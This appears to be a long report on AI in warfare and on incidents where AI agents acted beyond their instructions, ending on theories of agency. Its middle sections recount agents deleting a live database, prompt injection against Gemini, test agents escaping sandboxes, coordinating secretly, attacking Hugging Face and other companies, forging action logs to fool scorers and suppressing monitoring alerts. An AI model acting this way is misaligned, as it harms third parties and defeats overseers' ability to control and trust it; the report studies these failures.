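China is working on similar systems. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" at a Chinese military college that directed simulated wars. Both were research projects, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters use. But at least some headquarters probably use agents for staff work, because many Chinese companies offer capable models.

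### Maven and the pace of approval

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Its software picks out possible targets, and officers use the system to check them, match them with weapons and pass them on for a strike. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. NATO bought a version in 2025.

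Maven had about 50,000 American users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Much of the growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with helping the military to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The military could still have had time to check each target, because spending an hour on each one would have required 43 analysts on eight-hour shifts, a small number for the US military. But the total doesn't show whether the checks were careful, and in the remarks that Harper reports, neither Stanley nor his colleague mentioned how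 long anyone spent on a target.

In February 2024 Bloomberg quoted an American targeting officer who could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or under 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then. But with error rates like these, the officer's check is the main safeguard, and at 80 targets an hour it lasts 45 seconds instead of two minutes.

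The US military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is consistent with everything above, because an officer who approves a target after 45 seconds has made the final decision.

Armed forces also use language models in targeting. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance. If so, it is already hard to separate staff work from target selection. The model does not fire weapons, but a commander with limited time and missiles will probably start at the top of its list.

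### Lavender

The most detailed account of how people review a machine's targets comes from interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers, published in April 2024 by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. The officers described Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. They said it gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

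One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said they mainly checked whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At that speed, one person could get through the whole list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army reportedly knew from a manual check of several hundred names that about 10% were wrong. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

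A check like this catches very few of those errors. It removes a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man who has the same name as a militant or a militant's old phone. To catch that mistake, an officer would have to look at why the system marked him, which the officers said the army did not require for junior suspects.

The Israeli army rejects this description. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The army and the six sources disagree about what Lavender does, but less about the review, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it, especially under pressure to produce targets. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the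 system's records. Six consistent accounts from inside the programme are substantial evidence, though all six people chose to speak to journalists who are critical of the war, and others might have described it differently.

Lavender is hardly an agent. It assigns scores and takes no actions, so it meets none of the Index's criteria except perhaps a limited form of autonomy. Its user is nominally an approver on the five-role scale. The danger comes from combining an unreliable classifier with hasty approval, which can kill thousands of people without a more capable agent.

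### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once activated, are decades old and predate language models. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 to protect ships from missiles that arrive too fast for a person to aim at. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming object, judges whether it is a threat and fires. The crew decides when to switch it on and can switch it off, but doesn't approve each shot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the American rules on autonomy in weapons, counted at least 30 countries with similar defensive weapons.

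These weapons work in a narrow setting, where almost anything flying towards a warship at high speed is a missile. They can still fail badly. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men in the jet. The decision was theirs, but they had very little time and no better information than the system gave them.

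Israel's Harpy, an offensive weapon that dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives into any radar whose signal matches one on its list. A person picks the area and the type of radar, but not the particular radar.

A 2021 report by a UN panel of experts is good evidence that someone used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020, but poor evidence that the drone chose its own targets there. The panel wrote that drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, had "hunted down" retreating fighters, and many people believe this was the first time an autonomous weapon hunted down human beings. The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but didn't say that any Kargu-2 had attacked in this mode or killed anyone. Its manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks.

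### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, both sides fly small explosive drones by video. The pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it.

As with the homing drone described earlier, a person still chooses the target but can't cancel the attack afterwards. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If its link has failed, nobody can stop it if a child steps out from behind the target vehicle in that time.

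The best-known estimate, reported in March 2025 by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, is that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from between 10% and 20% to about 70% or 80%. At a 75% hit rate, one hit takes between one and two drones on average, compared with almost seven at 15%. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

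Savings like that give an army a strong reason to let software take over the last few seconds of flight. But the higher figure may reflect good conditions, such as a vehicle in the open, and the people who report such figures often make or use the equipment. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. An alternative to terminal guidance is a drone that trails a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't block and which keeps the pilot in control until impact.

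These drones were still rare in 2024. By Bondar's figures, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought that year had AI guidance, or about one in 200. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Production has evidently grown fast, but there is no reliable public count of how many such drones either side flew in 2026 or how many hit a target.

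Letting the drone choose its target is a much bigger step. Ukraine's military intelligence claimed in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets. Its analysts had examined wreckage and found a small commercial computer powerful enough for image recognition. This makes the claim plausible, but the computer doesn't show whether the drone or a person chooses what to attack. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

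Drone swarms divide the decisions in another way. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and at most eight, far fewer than the thousands people often imagine in a swarm. People choose the target. The drones then work out among themselves when to strike and which goes first, and adjust if one runs low on battery, without needing a pilot for each drone.

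| Weapon | What a person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Which incoming object to shoot, and when |
| Harpy | The area and the type of radar | Which radar to attack |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The individual target | The final approach |
| Swarmer's drones | The target | The order and timing of the attack |
| V2U, according to Ukraine | Presumably the area | Which target to attack |

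The Pentagon also wants to use language models to control drone swarms. In January 2026 it launched a $100 million competition for software that would let a commander direct a swarm in ordinary language. How much the model would decide depends on the order. It would have much more discretion if told to "stop anyone crossing the river" than if told to "send two drones to this bridge."

### American rules and the talks in Geneva

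The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and it leaves open what level of judgement is appropriate. A commander who activates a weapon in a suitable place, for a limited time, may have exercised enough.

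The directive also classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets an operator has selected, even if it flies the last stretch on its own. Most such weapons need no special approval. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields it. Defensive weapons like Phalanx are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

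This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether an army keeps to it. The same drone can wait for a pilot to mark a target or attack the first truck it recognises, depending on its software. Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them, but to check this one they would have to examine the code on every drone, and an army could change the code the next day. The directive is also only department policy, which the department can change without asking Congress.

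International rules would face the same difficulty, and so far there are none specific to autonomous weapons. The parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They were supposed to decide at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to start negotiating a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

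The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the final night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument", which might or might not be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the states had removed both. They finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

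Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a failure. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement. A diplomat quoted by Reuters, from a country that wants new laws, found it disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse". The states now have a deadline, but the countries that opposed binding rules can still veto them in 2028. The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing laws of war, which already forbid attacks on civilians, apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others. Supporters of a treaty reply that those laws depend on a person who can tell a civilian from a fighter, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when a machine makes a mistake.

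Some observers want states to leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Without a veto, states could agree on strict rules quickly. But the United States and Russia never joined those two treaties and would almost certainly stay out of a new one, so it would not bind the countries that build most of the weapons. It could still influence them, since many countries that never signed the landmine treaty stopped exporting mines after it was adopted.

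### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest dispute over what the US military may do with AI has been between the military and Anthropic, which supplies Claude. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in April 2026 that the military began using Claude in various operations in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

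In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "supply chain risk", a label the government can also use against suppliers it suspects of spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

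Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is about reliability. In *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (March 2026), Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in California, summarised the company's view that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. ("DoW" is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Amodei had said in February that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. The test results described earlier support the objection. Few people would accept a weapon that succeeded only four times out of five, though a model that completes tasks at that rate may be very useful to a programmer.

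The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a company having a say. Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product.

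If the Pentagon really has no such plans, the two sides were fighting over something that made no immediate difference to operations, though it could matter later. "Lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because neither American law nor any treaty bans them and Directive 3000.09 allows them after a review. Anthropic therefore had reason to think that accepting "all lawful uses" would permit what it wanted to rule out. The Pentagon had a reasonable worry too, since a phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers an agent that assigns drones to targets an officer has approved, and a commander wouldn't want to wait for a company's lawyers to answer that in the middle of a war.

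This explains why the Pentagon might refuse to buy Claude, but not why it also had to label Anthropic a risk to everyone else's contracts. The courts have split on the label. In California, Lin blocked the designation in March and set it aside on August 27, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing a designation under a different law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had denied in its court filings that it could interfere with a model already running on the military's systems, although it could, like any developer, train the next version differently.

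On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon barred its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court. The military evidently found Claude too useful to switch off at once, despite judging it too risky to keep. The air campaign against Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline.

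### What outsiders can't check

Armies rarely publish the records that would settle most of these arguments, such as how long an officer looked at a proposed target, how many proposals the officer rejected and how many strikes turned out to be mistakes. The Pentagon has published how many people use Maven, but that figure doesn't measure how well they use it. It has not published a list of the autonomous weapons that have passed its review.

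Even basic facts about who runs the Pentagon's AI work have become harder to find. In autumn 2026 its AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leadership from its website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven programme.

The information that becomes public is biased in different directions. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are, because that helps sell them. Armies have reason to understate the autonomy, because a human decision is easier to defend in law and in public. Their enemies will claim that the machines kill indiscriminately. The wreckage of a drone that hit a truck may show that the drone carried a capable computer, but usually only the army that launched it knows whether a pilot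 marked the truck first.

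## What happens when an agent does something nobody asked for?

The hackers and armed forces in the last three sections mostly got what they asked for from their machines. Agents have also done damage that nobody wanted. Some made mistakes, and others followed hostile instructions hidden in something they read. In the most serious recent cases, agents kept pursuing an assigned task in ways their developer had meant to prevent.

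### Mistakes

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, an American company. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. His instruction was only text in the model's context, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate the databases that agents use during development from live ones. An agent that makes the same mistake should then destroy only test data.

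An agent can also do harm by giving bad advice. In 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on a company forum. The agent also posted a public reply, which the engineer hadn't asked for. Its advice was wrong and led to employees having access for almost two hours to company and user data that they weren't authorised to see, as Bonifield reported for The Verge. Meta said that nobody had mishandled any user data. The agent did exceed its request, but a chatbot could have given the same bad advice.

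### Hostile instructions

An agent receives its user's request, web pages and emails as one long text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can therefore hijack an agent by placing instructions in something it is likely to read, which is known as prompt injection. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) reports that in 2025 the security company Tenable described three such weaknesses in Google's Gemini. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) explains that attackers could have used them to steal users' locations and saved information. Google fixed all three, but such repairs don't remove the underlying problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, warns that personal agents connected by email and shared documents have the ingredients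 for a worm, a hostile program that spreads by itself. A user can limit the damage by giving an agent that reads strangers' messages little access to anything valuable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells. The other, a research model that it never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated test environment without internet access, but on July 8 some of them began to leave it.

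Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's timeline, summarised by Dubach, runs from preparations on July 9 to July 13, when the company cut off access, and includes 17,613 recorded actions.

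OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

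The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started took no part in the attack. But more than 90% of the 533 that were active on this improvised message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. These were not typical agents, since many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Even so, the messages evidently led hundreds of agents to drop what they had been doing and, within hours, use a weakness that one agent had discovered.

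### What were the agents trying to achieve?

Both investigations concluded that the agents were acting to get a passing score on the test. Many had a task that was probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed these, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as the answer to any task. But the agents also assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could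 fool it.

Their assumption was wrong, because the scorer made no such check. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, a real one, largely to get around an obstacle that didn't exist.

The outside investigators' account of the motive seems better supported, since it rests on more than a thousand transcripts that include the models' written reasoning. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. They took no payment, and say that apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

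Neither account establishes exactly what the agents had been told. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the agents broke an explicit rule or did something nobody had thought to forbid.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the limits of the test, but joined anyway because it might help the others. Some early coverage was too kind to the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking. It also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he was probably right that damage was not the aim.

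The agents also organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would produce information for the rest. (The next section discusses whether such conduct shows that the agents had goals of their own.)

Many of the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them minor. When agents gave a reason, it was always to deceive the automatic scorer, never a person. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless the two reports are about different records. False entries meant for a scorer could also mislead people,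 because those who investigate an incident may have to rely on the same records.

### How training contributed

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and messages from other agents. But it also found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour for some time. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time from there. The result was correct, so the training software rewarded it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often.

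Taking a forbidden route to a goal is a predictable result of training by trial and reward. If the training software checks only whether the agent reached the goal, it rewards a forbidden route as much as a permitted one. When no permitted route reaches the goal, only a forbidden one can earn the reward.

The earliest signs came from ordinary work rather than hacking tests. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database and left a note asking any other agent that had the file to share it. A rare combination of events may explain why the July attack grew so large, but agents had already shown a tendency to take steps nobody had asked for.

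### Who noticed?

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to its report, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test but decided the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, one day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers these missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

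Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about a different problem. Agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where, Axios reports, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. It contacted Hugging Face on July 20, and the two companies' evidence matched. OpenAI made the findings public the next day.

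California's complaint gives a less flattering version, in which OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Both versions are partly true, because OpenAI heard about the attack from Hugging Face's announcement but discovered through its own investigation that its agents were probably behind it. In either version, hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without their developer knowing.

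### More than 80 losses of control

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of many incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment. The earlier cases involved RubyGems, which distributes software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and California says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

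A complaint presents one side's case, but OpenAI would find it hard to dispute this figure if it did come from the company. The figure is still difficult to interpret because the press accounts don't define a loss of control or give the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents in millions of runs would be a very low rate, but a lot could still go wrong because a single incident can involve 700 agents.

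### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

All four took place in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, didn't have to break out of anything.

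| Model | What it did | What it did once there were signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
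| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information about where they were, and an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. This was a reasonable first impression, but it relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

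Anthropic then tested those beliefs by restarting the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changing the evidence in front of them. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that mistaking the internet for a simulation was not the only reason it attacked. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

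Early in the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that someone had staged the environment.

In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless, because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way from Mythos 5. It knew it was attacking a real company, and it almost never questioned whether it had permission. When researchers added clues that it didn't have permission, it went ahead much less often.

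Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on the internal model, restarting it at various points. The model went on attacking in most of the new runs, so its earlier decision to stop looks less impressive.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they did, coordinate with other agents or pursue anything beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, falsified some of their records. But a model can mislead its supervisors without hiding anything. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system that reads models' reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model reasoned that the internet was simulated and the monitor accepted this.

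A company that judges its own models has a reason to be lenient. But Anthropic replaced a mild verdict with a harsher one, published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR access for an independent investigation. These steps make its account more credible. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but attacking strangers in three exercises out of ten would still be unacceptable in a human security tester.

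### Meta, Google and the British government's test

Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. In a statement quoted by Willison, Meta blamed the error on Irregular, an outside testing company that had also been Anthropic's partner. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular.

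The same testing company was involved in these incidents, and mistakes in the test arrangements seem to have let the models onto the internet, so the incidents don't show that models from three developers independently found a way out. They do suggest that models from different developers will attack real companies once they can reach them. The press reports give few details of what Meta and Google had told their models, so it is hard to judge whether those models were as reckless as Claude. Meta promised to publish a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

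On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error does not explain the incident.

### Tests, not products

Everything described since the start of the section on Hugging Face happened in developers' tests and training, not in products customers were using. Some official statements have blurred this distinction. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says only a small number of its own staff ever used it.

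Products have safeguards that the tests left out. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic calculated that the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Both developers made these estimates themselves, once they knew what to look for. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The spreadsheet agent's attempt in May makes that less certain, though the agent was in training and the attempt failed.

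The boundary between testing and use is also less clear than it was. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents already at work inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were not part of a test, although OpenAI was not selling them as products.

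### Who is responsible?

Courts can hold people responsible for attacks they order. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the plaintiffs in two lawsuits are asking California's courts to hold the company responsible.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group from New York, filed the first lawsuit on September 29. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the suit seeks a court order barring OpenAI and the agents it builds from entering computer systems without permission. LASST seeks no damages. To show that it has the right to sue, LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. This may be hard to establish because Hugging Face, the victim, is not a party to the case.

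The suit relies on California's law against hacking, which is aimed at people who knowingly enter a system without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's staff either knew as well or deliberately looked away. OpenAI's timeline contains evidence for both sides. The company didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended. But by late June some of its staff knew that agents had reached the internet without permission or were misusing internal systems, and the tests continued. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

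California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on November 16. It focuses on OpenAI's own conduct, so it depends less on what the agents or their supervisors knew. Bonta argues that developing and testing such models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total only about $200,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, but they could be far larger if every misled customer counts. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its practices is probably the greater threat.

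OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support its complaint about being singled out, and Anthropic took even longer to discover its own. But a company can still handle a common problem badly. OpenAI's agents broke out by their own efforts, after weeks of warnings, and acted in far greater numbers. A better argument for restraint is that Anthropic found its incidents only by looking for them, and companies may look less carefully if they expect to be sued over what they find.

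The California law AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Chan and colleagues had urged much the same principle in 2023. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, and developers can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. California says that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and the alarm of June 27 is likely to be some of its best evidence.

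Both cases are at an early stage, and reports of California's filing mention no ruling in LASST's case. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that the aim is legal mechanisms that tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or company. That requires knowing whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face learned this within days because OpenAI came forward, but Scott Shambaugh has nobody to sue because the owner of the agent that attacked him in February is anonymous.

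## Do these systems have goals of their own?

Everything in the previous sections could be true even if no AI system has goals of its own. Agents write software, break into networks and sometimes defy their instructions, but the people behind them may be the only ones who want anything. The answer depends on what it takes to have a goal and what makes a goal one's own, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about both.

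The coding agent from the first section is a good test case. It fixed some failing tests of login code and searched the project for a second fault without being told to.

### Five accounts of agency

On the most permissive account, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it helps predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, it can help to suppose that a chess program wants to capture the queen. This doesn't make everything an agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, points out that nobody predicts a pocket calculator any better by supposing that it wants to get its sums right.

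The coding agent easily passes Dennett's test. An observer who assumes that the agent wants the software tests to pass, and knows that the agent has just learned that one login session has no expiry time, will predict that it looks for the code that creates sessions. It did. Nobody could make that prediction by working through the model's billions of parameters. But several goals can predict the same behaviour, and every step the agent took fits both "it wants the tests to pass" and "it wants the login code to work".

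*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a kind of experiment that can separate such goals. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

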